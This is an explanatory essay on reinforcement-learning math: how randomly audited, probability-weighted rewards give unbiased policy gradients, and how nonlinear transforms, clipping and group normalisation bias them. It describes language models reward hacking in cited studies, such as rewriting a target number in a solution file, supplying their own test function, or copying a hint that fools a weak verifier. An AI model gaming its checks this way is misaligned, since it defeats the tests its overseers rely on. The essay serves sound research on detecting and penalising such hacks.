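# Why nonlinear transforms of an unbiased reward estimator yield biased policy updates

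## How randomly checked rewards can give a correct gradient on average

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model produces an output, a check assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. When a language model writes code, the check may be a handful of unit tests. Simple checks like these make mistakes, and training can reinforce the bad outputs they accept. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two environments where this happens. In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle, the model rewrites the target number in its own solution file so that the test passes. In the other, which uses LeetCode programming problems, the model supplies its own test function and the grader runs it. A stronger check would catch both tricks, but running it on every output is too expensive.

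One remedy is to send a random fraction of the outputs to an expensive, trusted judge and scale up the judge's scores so that the reward is correct on average. An estimate is unbiased if its average, over the randomness used to produce it, equals the true quantity. An unbiased reward gives an unbiased but noisier training update. This is guaranteed only if every step from reward to update is linear, and many steps in practical training are not.

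### The policy gradient

A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π over outputs y given a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training aims to raise the expected reward, J. There are far too many possible outputs to enumerate, so the trainer cannot compute J exactly, but it can estimate the gradient of J from a few samples. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest.

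Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the identity that makes this possible. For a single prompt, with sums over all outputs, the derivation fits on one line:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) s(y) ]

The first step holds as long as the reward of a given output does not depend on the parameters. The second uses ∇log π = ∇π / π. The factor s(y) = ∇log π(y) is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. So the policy gradient is an average over the policy's own outputs, and the trainer can estimate it by sampling outputs, multiplying each output's score function by its reward, and averaging the products. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992.

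The identity assumes that the samples come from the policy being trained. In large systems this is only roughly true. Han and Hu explain that a separate inference engine usually generates the outputs, and its token probabilities differ slightly from the training engine's even when the parameters are identical. An importance weight corrects for this difference by scaling each sample to make up for how much more or less often the inference engine produces that output than the trained policy would. Everything below assumes the two policies are the same.

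### The scaled reward

In the identity, the reward only multiplies the score function. We can therefore replace it with a random number whose average for each output equals the true reward.

Call a check by the trusted judge an audit. Let p be the audit probability, the chance that the judge audits a given output, and let m be 1 if the audit happens and 0 if it does not. If r is the reward the judge would give, the scaled reward is m r/p. The trainer uses r/p for an audited output and zero for every other. With the output held fixed, the average over the audit draw is

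E[ m r/p | y ] = p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r

Often an easily computed reward a is also available for every output. The second form of the scaled reward starts from a and corrects it when the output is audited. If c is the value the output should receive after an audit, the scaled reward is a + m(c − a)/p. Since m/p averages to 1, the scaled reward averages to a + (c − a) = c.

Li and colleagues use this form as one of their audit designs. In Countdown-Code, an output that passes the weak test earns 1.2, and they want a hack to receive a penalty of −0.8. At p = 0.28, a caught hack receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, and an uncaught one keeps its 1.2. The average, weighted by 0.28 and 0.72, is the intended −0.8.

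The gradient estimate inherits the property in one more line. Write R for the scaled reward in either form, and r for its target. Given the output, the score function is a constant, so

E[ R s(y) ] = E[ E[R | y] s(y) ] = E[ r s(y) ] = ∇J

The outer average is over the outputs the policy samples, and the inner average is over the random draw that decides which of those outputs the judge checks. The gradient is correct on average even if the proxy reward a is badly wrong, and the trainer doesn't need to predict which outputs are hacks.

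The weighting comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, considered samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by that member's probability of inclusion and adds up the results. Penn State's course page *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A sample of two draws includes them with probabilities 0.51, 0.36 and 0.75. The estimate ranges from 16.67 to 54.90 and never equals 42, but its average over all possible samples, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 42. In the training problem, the outputs in a batch correspond to the farms, and each output's reward times its score function corresponds to a farm's wheat.

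### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the trainer knows p, the chance of an audit. If the true chance is 0.2 and the trainer divides by 0.1, the scaled reward in its first form averages to twice r. An error by the same factor for every output only rescales the gradient, but an error that varies between outputs changes its direction, because some kinds of output then get more weight than they should.

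The audit probability must also be above zero for every output. If the judge can never see some class of outputs, the first form gives them all a reward of zero and the second leaves them with the cheap reward, even if it is wrong. Auditing more of the other outputs does not fix this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a minimum audit probability for this reason. The paper studies the related problem of choosing the best of several service configurations, such as chatbot variants, when a language model scores every case for about a cent and a human review costs perhaps twenty. Its estimator also adds the human score minus the model score, divided by the audit probability, to the cheap score.

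The probability of an audit may depend on anything visible beforehand, including the prompt, the output and the cheap score, but once those are given, the draw must be independent of the verdict. Suppose a review system abandons any audit that runs past a time limit, and wrong programs hang more often than right ones. Completed audits then over-represent correct programs, and dividing by the nominal p cannot correct that. Auditing suspicious-looking outputs more often is harmless, as long as the trainer logs the probability it used and divides by it. Ao and colleagues prove that a plain average of audited outcomes, which skips this division, can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited audits if the cheap score influences which cases are audited.

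Last, the judge must make no systematic error. If it scores a class of outputs too high on average, their average scaled reward is too high by the same amount. Audits remove the weaker check's bias but not the judge's. Random errors that average to zero for each output only add noise. Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong verifier whose errors do not depend on the policy. This assumption is convenient but may not hold for a policy that has already learned to fool one check.

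The audits don't have to be independent of each other. The judge can pick outputs in groups or one at a time, and the average gradient will be the same as long as each output has the same probability of being audited either way.

### The price in variance

The mean survives any positive p, but the noise does not stay put. The square of m r/p is r²/p² with probability p and zero otherwise, so it averages to r²/p. Subtracting the squared mean r² leaves

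Var( m r/p | y ) = r²/p − r² = r² (1 − p)/p

For an output whose true reward is 1, the numbers grow quickly:

| Audit probability p | Scaled reward after an audit | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 9.95 |

The same expression is the first term of the variance formula that Penn State gives for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The second term involves pairs of units and is zero when the selections are independent. When selections are dependent, as in audits of whole groups, the second term changes the estimator's variance but not its mean.

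The variance from random auditing adds to the ordinary variance from sampling outputs. In the gradient estimate, it is multiplied by the squared length of the score function, and averaging over n outputs divides it by n. Low audit rates are therefore less of a problem than they appear from the table. For outputs with reward 1, auditing contributes (1 − p)/(np) to the variance of an average reward, where np is the expected number of audits. With 100 expected audits, auditing half of 200 outputs gives 0.005, and auditing one in a hundred of 10,000 outputs gives 0.0099. The noise therefore depends mostly on how many audits the judge performs, although the reward estimate for each audited output is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

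The second form of the scaled reward has variance (c − a)²(1 − p)/p, which is zero wherever the cheap reward was already right, but it is not always less noisy than the first. With rewards of 0 and 1, the noise in the first form falls on the correct outputs, since an incorrect output has r = 0 and scores zero whether or not the judge checks it. The noise in the second form falls on the outputs that the cheap check got wrong. Ignoring differences in the length of the score function, the second form is less noisy overall when the cheap check's error rate is below the policy's success rate q. For example, the cheap reward adds noise when the policy mostly hacks and the cheap check mostly accepts the hacks.

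The audit probability p can also vary from case to case. Ao and colleagues show that, for estimating a mean at a fixed average audit rate, the best p is proportional to the root-mean-square gap between the preliminary score and the audit verdict among cases that look alike before the audit. Cases where the preliminary score is less reliable should therefore be audited more often.

### Steps that leave the average alone

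Several further operations turn the scaled reward into a parameter update, and some of them add no bias. One is averaging over outputs and prompts, since the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Another is multiplying by a learning rate chosen in advance.

A baseline b is a reference level that the trainer subtracts from every reward to reduce variance, so that an output counts for how much better or worse it did than expected. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged if b is independent of the output given the prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, the score function s(y) = ∇log π(y) averages to zero under the policy: Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0. The extra term E[b s(y)] is therefore zero as well. Han and Hu note that the baseline for one output may depend on the other outputs for the same prompt. For example, with a leave-one-out baseline,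 the trainer samples K outputs for one prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean of the other K − 1 rewards.

Many systems subtract the mean of the whole group instead, and the result is the centred advantage. The group mean contains the output's own reward, so it is not independent of that output, and the argument above fails. The damage turns out to be trivial. Let r̄ be the group mean and bᵢ the mean of the rewards other than rᵢ. Then r̄ = rᵢ/K + bᵢ(K − 1)/K, and so

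rᵢ − r̄ = (rᵢ − bᵢ) (K − 1)/K

The expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to (K − 1)/K of its length, where K is the group size. This is 7/8 for a group of eight and 15/16 for a group of sixteen. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, derives the same shrinkage from including each output in its own baseline. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the baselines with and without that output as equivalent up to a rescaling of the learning rate. That holds if every group is the same size; otherwise, prompts with smaller groups count for a little less.

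Replacing true rewards with scaled ones leaves the average advantages unchanged. Suppose a group of four outputs has true rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the judge checks each output with probability p = 0.1. A full audit gives centred advantages of 0.75 for the correct output and −0.25 for each of the others. Under random audits, nine times in ten the judge does not check the correct output, so all the scaled rewards and advantages are zero. The other one time in ten, the correct output has a scaled reward of 1/0.1 = 10, the group mean is 2.5, and the advantages are 7.5 and −2.5. Averaged over both cases, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, the same as under a full audit.

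Li and colleagues prove the general statement as a lemma. With centred advantages, the audit design affects the expected gradient for a given batch only through the product of each hack's audit probability and the size of its correction. Dividing each correction by its audit probability therefore gives the same expected gradient as a full audit.

### A current use: estimating the gradient of hacking

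In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply the weighting to hacks, which they define as wrong outputs that the cheap verifier accepts. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on automatic checks.) They want the gradient of the probability of hacking so that training can reduce that probability. The probability equals the expected value of a reward that is 1 on hacks and 0 on all other outputs. By the policy gradient identity, its gradient is the average, over the policy's outputs, of this reward times the score function.

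The trainer does not know which outputs are hacks, so the judge audits each accepted output with a known, positive probability p. Each hack the judge finds contributes its score function divided by p, and every other output, including any unaudited hack, contributes zero. The estimate is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of outputs generated. Its average is the true gradient, by the argument already given. The requirement of a positive p does not apply to rejected outputs, because they cannot be hacks and their contribution is known to be zero without an audit.

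Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and an error in the rest, so copying the hint earned the verifier's reward despite being wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly. After 20 rounds of training on the verifier's reward alone, it answered 2.2% correctly, while the verifier accepted 99.4% of its outputs. With the audit-based correction, it answered 97.2% correctly when the judge audited every accepted output and 95.2% when the judge audited a quarter of them, averaged over five runs. Auditing a quarter took 72 audits per run instead of 293.

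These results are encouraging about the audited direction, but they have two limits. At p = 0.25, a caught hack has a weight of only 4, compared with 100 at a 1% audit rate. Also, the estimated gradient of hacking is unbiased before further processing, but in the language-model runs, Moya and colleagues removed its component along an estimated reward gradient and rescaled the remainder to a fixed length before updating the parameters.

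## Why averages pass through linear operations only

Suppose the trainer applies a function f to each scaled reward before multiplying it by the score function. At an audit rate of 1%, an audited success has a scaled reward of 100, so f might be a square root or a cap that keeps such values from dominating the batch. The scaled reward averages to the true reward r, but f of the scaled reward does not in general average to f(r). The direction of the error follows from Jensen's inequality.

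### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. For example, x² is convex and √x is concave. Jensen's inequality states that E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) for a convex f and any random X with a finite mean. For a concave f, the inequality reverses. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (2026) describes the inequality as a generalization of the straight-line property of convex functions, and calls the difference between its two sides the Jensen gap. In the training problem, this gap is the bias that f introduces.

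For a given output, the scaled reward is either r/p or zero, so the two-point case is enough. After the transform, the average over the audit draw is

f̄(r) = (1 − p) f(0) + p f(r/p)

The effective reward f̄(r) = p f(r/p) + (1 − p) f(0) is the average of f when the estimator equals r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. On the graph of f, the straight line between the points at 0 and r/p has height f̄(r) at the true reward r, because r lies a fraction p of the way from 0 to r/p. The graph has height f(r) there, so f̄(r) is at least f(r) when f is convex and at most f(r) when f is concave.

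For non-negative rewards, the two heights agree for every r and p only if f is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of x. If we set r = pu for any positive u, agreement requires f(pu) = (1 − p) f(0) + p f(u) for every p between 0 and 1, so the graph is a straight line from 0 to u. Since u can be as large as we like, the whole graph is straight. If rewards can also be negative, f may bend at zero without causing bias, because scaling never changes a reward's sign. But even a bend at zero can cause bias in the form that starts from an easily obtained reward, a + m(c − a)/p. Its effective reward is (1 − p) f(a) + p f(a + (c − a)/p), and the two values inside f can lie on either side of any bend.

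Squaring the estimate makes the effective reward r²/p instead of r², and taking its square root makes it √(pr) instead of √r. At r = 1 and p = 0.01, a full audit would give 1 in both cases, but random auditing gives an average of 100 for the square and 0.1 for the square root. A larger batch does not remove this bias, because it only brings the batch average closer to 100 or 0.1.

If the goal is an unbiased estimate of f(r), the trainer can apply f to the judge's reward first and scale afterwards, because m f(r)/p averages to f(r). However, the result can again be very large, which f may have been meant to prevent.

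Statisticians who use audits to correct a model's labels rely on the same condition. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) adds the audited error, divided by the audit probability, to the predicted label, and uses the corrected label in the equations that define a logistic regression. Those equations are nonlinear in the regression's coefficients, but the condition holds because they are linear in the label. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) calls its version of this setting "outcome-affine". The policy gradient is also linear in the reward.

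### How large the bias is

When f is smooth and the scaled reward R stays close to r, a Taylor expansion gives an estimate:

f(R) ≈ f(r) + f′(r)(R − r) + ½ f″(r)(R − r)²

The middle term averages to zero because R is unbiased, and (R − r)² averages to the variance, r²(1 − p)/p. Therefore

bias ≈ ½ f″(r) r² (1 − p)/p

The bias grows with the curvature of f and with the noise. The formula is exact for the square, whose second derivative is 2. At r = 1 and p = 0.01 it gives a bias of 99, because the squared estimate averages 100 instead of 1. For the square root, whose second derivative at 1 is −1/4, the formula gives a bias of −12.4, but the true bias is −0.9. The formula would put the average square root at −11.4, which is impossible because square roots are never negative.

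An exact identity that Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, derive shows where the formula goes wrong. They replace the constant ½ f″(r) with a function of the value that R takes:

bias = E[ h(R)(R − r)² ], where h(x) = [ f(x) − f(r) − f′(r)(x − r) ] / (x − r)²

Close to r, h equals ½ f″(r). Further away, it depends on the curvature everywhere between r and x. For the square root with r = 1, h is −0.125 near 1 but only −0.004 at 100, because the graph flattens. The value 100 accounts for 99% of the variance, so the approximation multiplies nearly all the variance by −0.125, which is thirty times too large in magnitude. In the exact sum, the audited case contributes −0.405 and the unaudited case −0.495.

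The approximation can be poor even at a high audit rate. Unaudited outputs still score zero, however rare they are, and the square root is so steep near zero that an expansion around 1 is inaccurate there. At p = 0.9, the formula gives a bias of −0.014, but the true bias is −0.051. The expansion works when both possible values of the scaled reward are near the target, as they are when the trainer starts from a proxy reward that is almost right. With a proxy reward of 0.9, a target of 1 and p = 0.5, the scaled reward is either 0.9 or 1.1, and the formula and exact calculation both give −0.00125.

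So far, the function has been applied to each reward before averaging. If it is applied after averaging, more data does reduce the bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies objectives such as fairness, where the trainer maximizes a concave function of several expected rewards. The gradient contains that function's derivative at the true expected rewards, which the trainer can only estimate. Even unbiased estimates of the rewards give a biased estimate of the derivative, but with B sampled trajectories the bias shrinks like 1/√B, or like 1/B if the function is smooth enough.

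The remedy for the slower case uses inverse probability weighting a second time. The trainer draws a random level Q with probability 2^−Q, samples 2^Q trajectories, computes the derivative from all of them and from half of them, and multiplies the difference by 2^Q. It then adds this weighted difference to an estimate from one trajectory. On average, the result equals the value that the largest permitted batch would give, but the expected number of trajectories grows only logarithmically with that batch size.

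### The gradient of a different objective

With f applied to each reward, the expected update still has an exact description. Suppose f and p do not depend on the policy's parameters. Write f̄(y) for the effective reward of output y. Then

E[ f(R) s(y) ] = E[ E[f(R) | y] s(y) ] = E[ f̄(y) s(y) ] = ∇E[ f̄(y) ]

The argument is the same as for the plain scaled reward, with f̄ replacing r. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, also replaces a noisy reward with its conditional mean. Davis and Recht (2025) note in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the policy gradient identity holds for the expected value of any function of the sampled output.

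The expected update therefore equals the gradient of the expected effective reward, which makes the update a biased estimate of ∇J. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) similarly proves that when rewards have a systematic error b, the expected update equals the true gradient plus the gradient of the expected error. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is its variance plus the squared length of that extra gradient, and sampling more trajectories shrinks only the variance.

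In the auditing problem, b is f̄(y) − r(y), and it has two sources. The difference between f(r) and r comes from the choice of transform and would remain under a full audit. The difference between f̄ and f(r) comes from applying the transform to a randomly scaled reward. An error that is equal for every output to a prompt, however large, has no effect on the expected update, because the score function averages to zero.

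The condition that f and p do not depend on the parameters is necessary. When the reward does depend on them, the general formula in *Loaded DiCE* (2019) has a second term, the average gradient of the reward. For example, a trainer might set each output's audit probability from the policy's own confidence. With an affine f this is harmless, since f̄ does not depend on p. With a nonlinear f, the effective reward changes whenever the policy changes, and the usual update leaves out the second term. Each update then follows the gradient of an objective that holds the effective rewards at their current values, so the objective changes slightly from one update to the next.

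### What the new objective rewards

Depending on how f̄ relates to r, the transform may change only the scale of the update, or it may change the weighting between prompts or the preference between outputs for the same prompt.

If f̄ = αr + β with the same positive α everywhere, only the scale of the expected gradient changes. The constant β drops out, and α acts as a change of learning rate. Some reward errors have this form. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flip test results at random, and at an error rate of 10% the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8r. Without any nonlinear step, the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.8 of its length. Under random auditing, the square and the square root have effective rewards r²/p and √(pr), which are constant multiples of r² and √r at a single audit rate. The expected gradient therefore has the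 same direction as under a full audit with the same transform, even though the rewards are off by a factor of 100 for the square and 10 for the square root.

If α is constant within each prompt but differs between prompts, the weighting between prompts changes. When rewards are 0 or 1 and f is the square root, α is √p, so a prompt whose outputs the judge audits 50% of the time counts about seven times as much as one whose outputs it audits 1% of the time. It is less clear how much harm this does, because some training methods also weight prompts unequally. Davis and Recht analyse training with 0/1 rewards as maximizing the average, over prompts, of an increasing function of the success rate q. If the trainer samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers and trains only on those, the function is log q and each prompt's gradient has weight 1/q. A prompt with a 1% success rate then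 counts fifty times as much as one with a 50% success rate.

For a single prompt, maximizing any of these functions is the same problem. With many prompts, a policy flexible enough to answer all of them correctly would also be optimal under any of the functions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function over q itself, and they say the practical effect with many prompts is hard to guess. The weighting should matter most when the policy cannot learn to answer every prompt correctly, or when training stops before it does.

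The most serious of these effects is a change in which output the policy prefers for a given prompt, because no learning rate or choice of prompts can undo it. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) gives an example without audits. In a bowling game of one throw, every policy that reliably hits at least one pin becomes optimal when the reward is clipped to at most 1.

Random auditing can produce a similar effect even when the transform works well under full audits. Suppose a model can write code in two styles. The cautious style always passes 40% of the tests, for a reward of 0.4. The ambitious style passes all of them half the time and none otherwise, for an average reward of 0.5. The trainer uses f(x) = log(1 + x) to compress large values.

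| | Cautious style | Ambitious style |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average of f(r) under a full audit | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Average effective reward at p = 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.023 |

The update correctly favours the ambitious style with full audits, but favours the cautious one at a 1% audit rate. After scaling, f receives 40 and 100 instead of 0.4 and 1, and the logarithm is so flat in that range that a reward of 0.4 counts 80% as much as a perfect score. The expected update therefore has the wrong sign, and taking more samples would make an update in the wrong direction more likely.

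In this example, the transform preserves the order of individual outputs, because with one audit rate and an increasing f, a higher true reward always means a higher effective reward. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) proves that multiplying each output's probability by an increasing, positive function of its reward, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, cannot lower the expected reward. But it adds that fitting the model's parameters to these new probabilities may cancel the gain. The model in the example can only choose between styles. It cannot keep the ambitious style's successes and discard its failures, so the distances between rewards matter as well as their order.

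### When rewards take only two values

Many checks return only pass or fail, and this gives considerable protection. Let the reward be 0 or 1, let every output have the same audit probability, and let f be increasing. The effective reward then has two values, f(0) for wrong outputs and (1 − p) f(0) + p f(1/p) for correct ones. Any function on two points is affine, so

f̄(r) = f(0) + p [ f(1/p) − f(0) ] r

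The expected update is ∇J multiplied by the factor in front of r. Because that factor is positive, the expected update points in exactly the same direction as ∇J, however nonlinear f is. For the logarithm above at p = 0.01, the factor is 0.046.

The scaled reward is always 0 or 1/p, so f(R) is an affine function of R in every draw as well as on average. Once the trainer subtracts the group mean, f multiplies the signal and the noise by the same number. A transform meant to reduce variance therefore does no more here than a smaller learning rate would.

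Graded rewards remove the protection because a third value need not lie on the line through the other two, as the reward of 0.4 showed. Unequal audit rates remove it even when the rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose the judge audits suspicious-looking outputs at a rate of 0.5 and the rest at 0.01. This is harmless with plain scaled rewards. With a square root, a correct output has an effective reward of 0.71 if it looks suspicious and 0.1 if it does not, so training would teach the model to produce suspicious-looking outputs. A square has the opposite effect, with an effective reward of 2 for a correct output that looks suspicious and 100 for one that does not.

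Starting from a proxy reward also removes the protection, even at a single audit rate, because the scaled reward then has more than two values. An example is p = 0.1 with f as the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth increasing function that levels off at −1 and 1.

| Output | Target | Scaled reward if unaudited / audited | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the cheap check accepts it | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.76 |
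| Correct, but the cheap check rejects it | 1 | 0 / 10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, but the cheap check accepts it | 0 | 1 / −9 | 0.59 |
| Wrong, and the cheap check rejects it | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The averages would equal the targets without the transform, but with it a hack earns 0.59 on average, far more than an honest failure and almost six times as much as a correct answer that the cheap check rejects. This happens because the transform reduces the rare penalty of −9, which was supposed to cancel the hack's usual reward of 1, to −1.

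### Transforms that depend on the rest of the batch

So far, f has been a fixed function of one reward. Many training systems also use quantities computed from other outputs, such as the standard deviation of rewards in the group, so an output's transformed reward depends on which other outputs the policy produced.

A simple case is dividing each reward by the largest in its group. Suppose groups have two outputs and rewards are 0, 0.4 or 1. An output with reward 0.4 receives 0.4 if its companion scored 1, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0.94 when the policy produces outputs with reward 1 10% of the time, and 0.46 when it produces them 90% of the time, even though neither the output nor its audit has changed. Each output has an average value at any given moment, but that value shifts as the policy learns, so no fixed effective reward exists and the theorem does not apply. The same is true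 if the trainer subtracts the group mean and then applies a nonlinear function. Applying the function first and then subtracting the mean is safe, because the later step is linear.

An overall objective may still exist in special cases. Davis and Recht prove that with 0/1 rewards and full checking, a broad family of group-based weightings gives the gradient of some function of the success rate for each prompt. There is no such guarantee with graded rewards.

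The average reward of each output is also no longer enough to predict the update. Plesner and colleagues demonstrate this with standardized advantages. They flip the test results of a whole group at once with probability 10% in one condition, and flip each output's results independently at the same rate in another. Every output has the same average reward in both conditions. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of its advantages, so the average advantage is 0.8 times its error-free value. Independent flips have no such simple effect. When they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, the best validation score averaged 0.891 over six runs with whole-group flips, 0.864 over two runs with independent flips, and 0.900 over four runs without errors. The two conditions also differ in how noisy the updates are, so the gap between them does not measure bias alone.

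The bias from dividing by a statistic depends on how many outputs are used to compute it. *ViRA* considers dividing the gradient step by a quantity computed from the whole batch. As the batch grows, this quantity approaches a constant, and dividing by a constant is linear. The step is therefore not exactly unbiased for any finite batch, but its direction approaches the correct one. Groups of eight or sixteen outputs are too small for this argument to apply, particularly at low audit rates, when most groups contain one audited output or none.

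The rule also applies to nonlinear operations on the gradient itself. Li and colleagues point out that adaptive optimizers and gradient clipping can turn an unbiased gradient into a biased parameter update.

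## What clipping does to the expected update

Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit. Trainers apply it to rewards, importance weights, probability ratios and gradients, usually to keep a few extreme values from dominating an update. Because a clip is a simple function, its effect on the expected update is often easy to calculate exactly.

### Capping the scaled reward

Suppose true rewards are non-negative and the trainer caps every scaled reward at C. An audited output receives r/p or C, whichever is smaller, and an unaudited output still receives zero. The effective reward, whose expected value the average update increases, is

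p · min(r/p, C) + (1 − p) · 0 = min(r, pC)

On average, capping the scaled reward at C has the same effect as capping the true reward at pC. With p = 0.1 and C = 5, that cap is 0.5.

| True score | Scaled reward after an audit | After the cap | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The two better outputs have the same effective reward, so the expected update no longer favours a perfect answer over one that scores 0.6. Once all of the policy's outputs for a prompt score at least 0.5, their effective rewards are equal and the expected update for that prompt is zero. Individual updates still vary, because each scaled reward is either 0 or 5.

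Outputs audited at different rates have different ceilings on their effective reward. With the same cap of 5, an output that scores 1.0 and is audited at a rate of 0.1 has a ceiling of 0.5, so its effective reward is 0.5. An output that scores 0.6 and is audited at a rate of 0.5 has a ceiling of 2.5, so its effective reward stays at 0.6. The worse output now has the higher effective reward. Capping the judge's score before dividing by p would give every output the same ceiling, but would again allow very large scaled rewards.

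### A floor under the penalty

Clipping can do more damage when the trainer starts from a cheap reward a and corrects it after an audit. Here the large values are often penalties, so the clip that matters is a floor F. If the target is c, an audited output receives a + (c − a)/p or F, whichever is larger, and the effective reward is

max( c, (1 − p)a + pF )

The Countdown-Code numbers from the first section can illustrate clipping, although Li and colleagues did not put a floor under their rewards. At p = 0.28, a hack received 1.2 if uncaught and −5.94 if caught, for an average of −0.8. A floor of −1 raises that average to 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 1 = 0.58. An honest, well-formed failure receives 0.2, so training would favour the hack, even though every caught hack gets the lowest reward in the batch.

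In a group of four hacks and four honest failures, a hack's centred advantage averages +0.5 without audits, −0.5 with audits but no floor, and +0.19 with both. With the floor, the audits therefore weaken the push towards hacking but do not reverse it.

Hacks would be less rewarding than honest failures at this audit rate only if the floor were below −2.37. The floor would have to be below −8.8 at p = 0.1, and below −98.8 at p = 0.01. With the floor at −1, a trainer would have to audit more than 45% of accepted outputs.

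Clipping the gradient can also reverse the sign of the expected update. Li and colleagues limit the gradient's length to 1 in both of their environments. For example, a batch might contain one hack and one honest failure whose score functions differ by a vector of length 1. The hack's centred advantage is 0.5 if the judge misses it (probability 0.72) and −3.07 if the judge catches it (probability 0.28), which averages to −0.5. Clipping the second gradient to length 1 changes the average to 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.28 × 1 = +0.08. A larger batch does help here, because the trainer averages before clipping. With hundreds of such pairs, the average gradient would nearly always be close to −0.5 and the limit would rarely matter.

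### Clipped importance weights

Importance weights raise the same problem. If a policy μ generated the outputs and the trainer wants the gradient for π, the weight is w(y) = π(y)/μ(y), which is very large when μ rarely produces an output that π often produces. *Double Clipping* (2023) describes how this happens when a company uses an old system's logs to estimate how well a new one would do. Adding randomness to the old system keeps the weights small but gives users worse results, while too little makes some choices so rare that their weights become huge.

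The usual remedy is to replace w with min(w, U) for some upper limit U. The average weight on output y is then μ(y) · min(w(y), U) = min(π(y), Uμ(y)) instead of π(y). This has the same form as min(r, pC), with μ(y), the probability of sampling the output, in place of p, the probability of auditing it.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, bound the resulting bias for a clip on both sides. They consider one token at a time and restrict w to the range from 1 − d to 1 + d. If no advantage exceeds A in size and no score function is longer than G, then

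length of the bias ≤ A · G · E[ Σ ( |π(y) − μ(y)| − d μ(y) )₊ ]

The sum runs over possible next tokens, the average is over prompts and the text so far, and the subscript + means that negative terms count as zero. Suppose μ gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, while π gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. At d = 0, which is equivalent to using no weights, the sum is 0.2. It falls to 0.1 at d = 0.1 and to zero at d = 0.2, where the range includes both weights.

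Wu and Xu also measured the bias for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions. They generated tokens with a faster, less precise version of the model and computed gradients with a 32-bit version. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the gradient's length.

| Version that generates the tokens | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16), batches of 50 | 3.08 | 1.52 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
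| 8-bit weights | 11.42 | 9.75 | 8.18 | 5.47 |

Without weights, the theoretical bound was 9 to 11 times the measured bias. The measurements cover only the gradient with respect to the model's output scores for the first token, with an artificial advantage based on each token's rank. They still show that clipped weights can be much better than no weights, and that a narrow clipping range can leave half of the bias when the two versions differ a lot. *AIS* (2026), a paper on training with low-precision generation, assumes in part of its analysis that the bias from truncation is negligible next to the bias from using no weights. This assumption is safer when the upper limit is large, because the truncation bias vanishes as the limit grows.

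The weight of a whole output is the product of its token weights, so 100 tokens with a weight of 1.05 each give the output a weight of about 131. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats clipping as a compromise between keeping such weights and dropping them. It drops them when distilling a model's improved second attempts into its first attempts, on the view that the mild bias is less harmful than the variance.

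The bias is uneven across tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rare tokens have the most variable ratios, so truncation reduces their weight most often. It suggests that this is why truncated weights hurt training in its experiments.

Random audits add no further bias here. The clipped weight multiplies the reward but does not depend on it, so the update is still linear in the reward, and the scaled reward can replace the true one.

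### Adding back what truncation removes

The bias from truncation has a known form, so in principle the trainer can add the missing part back. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, did this for an agent called ACER, which learned Atari games and control tasks partly from stored experience. They split the importance weight into two parts:

w = min(w, U) + (w − U)₊

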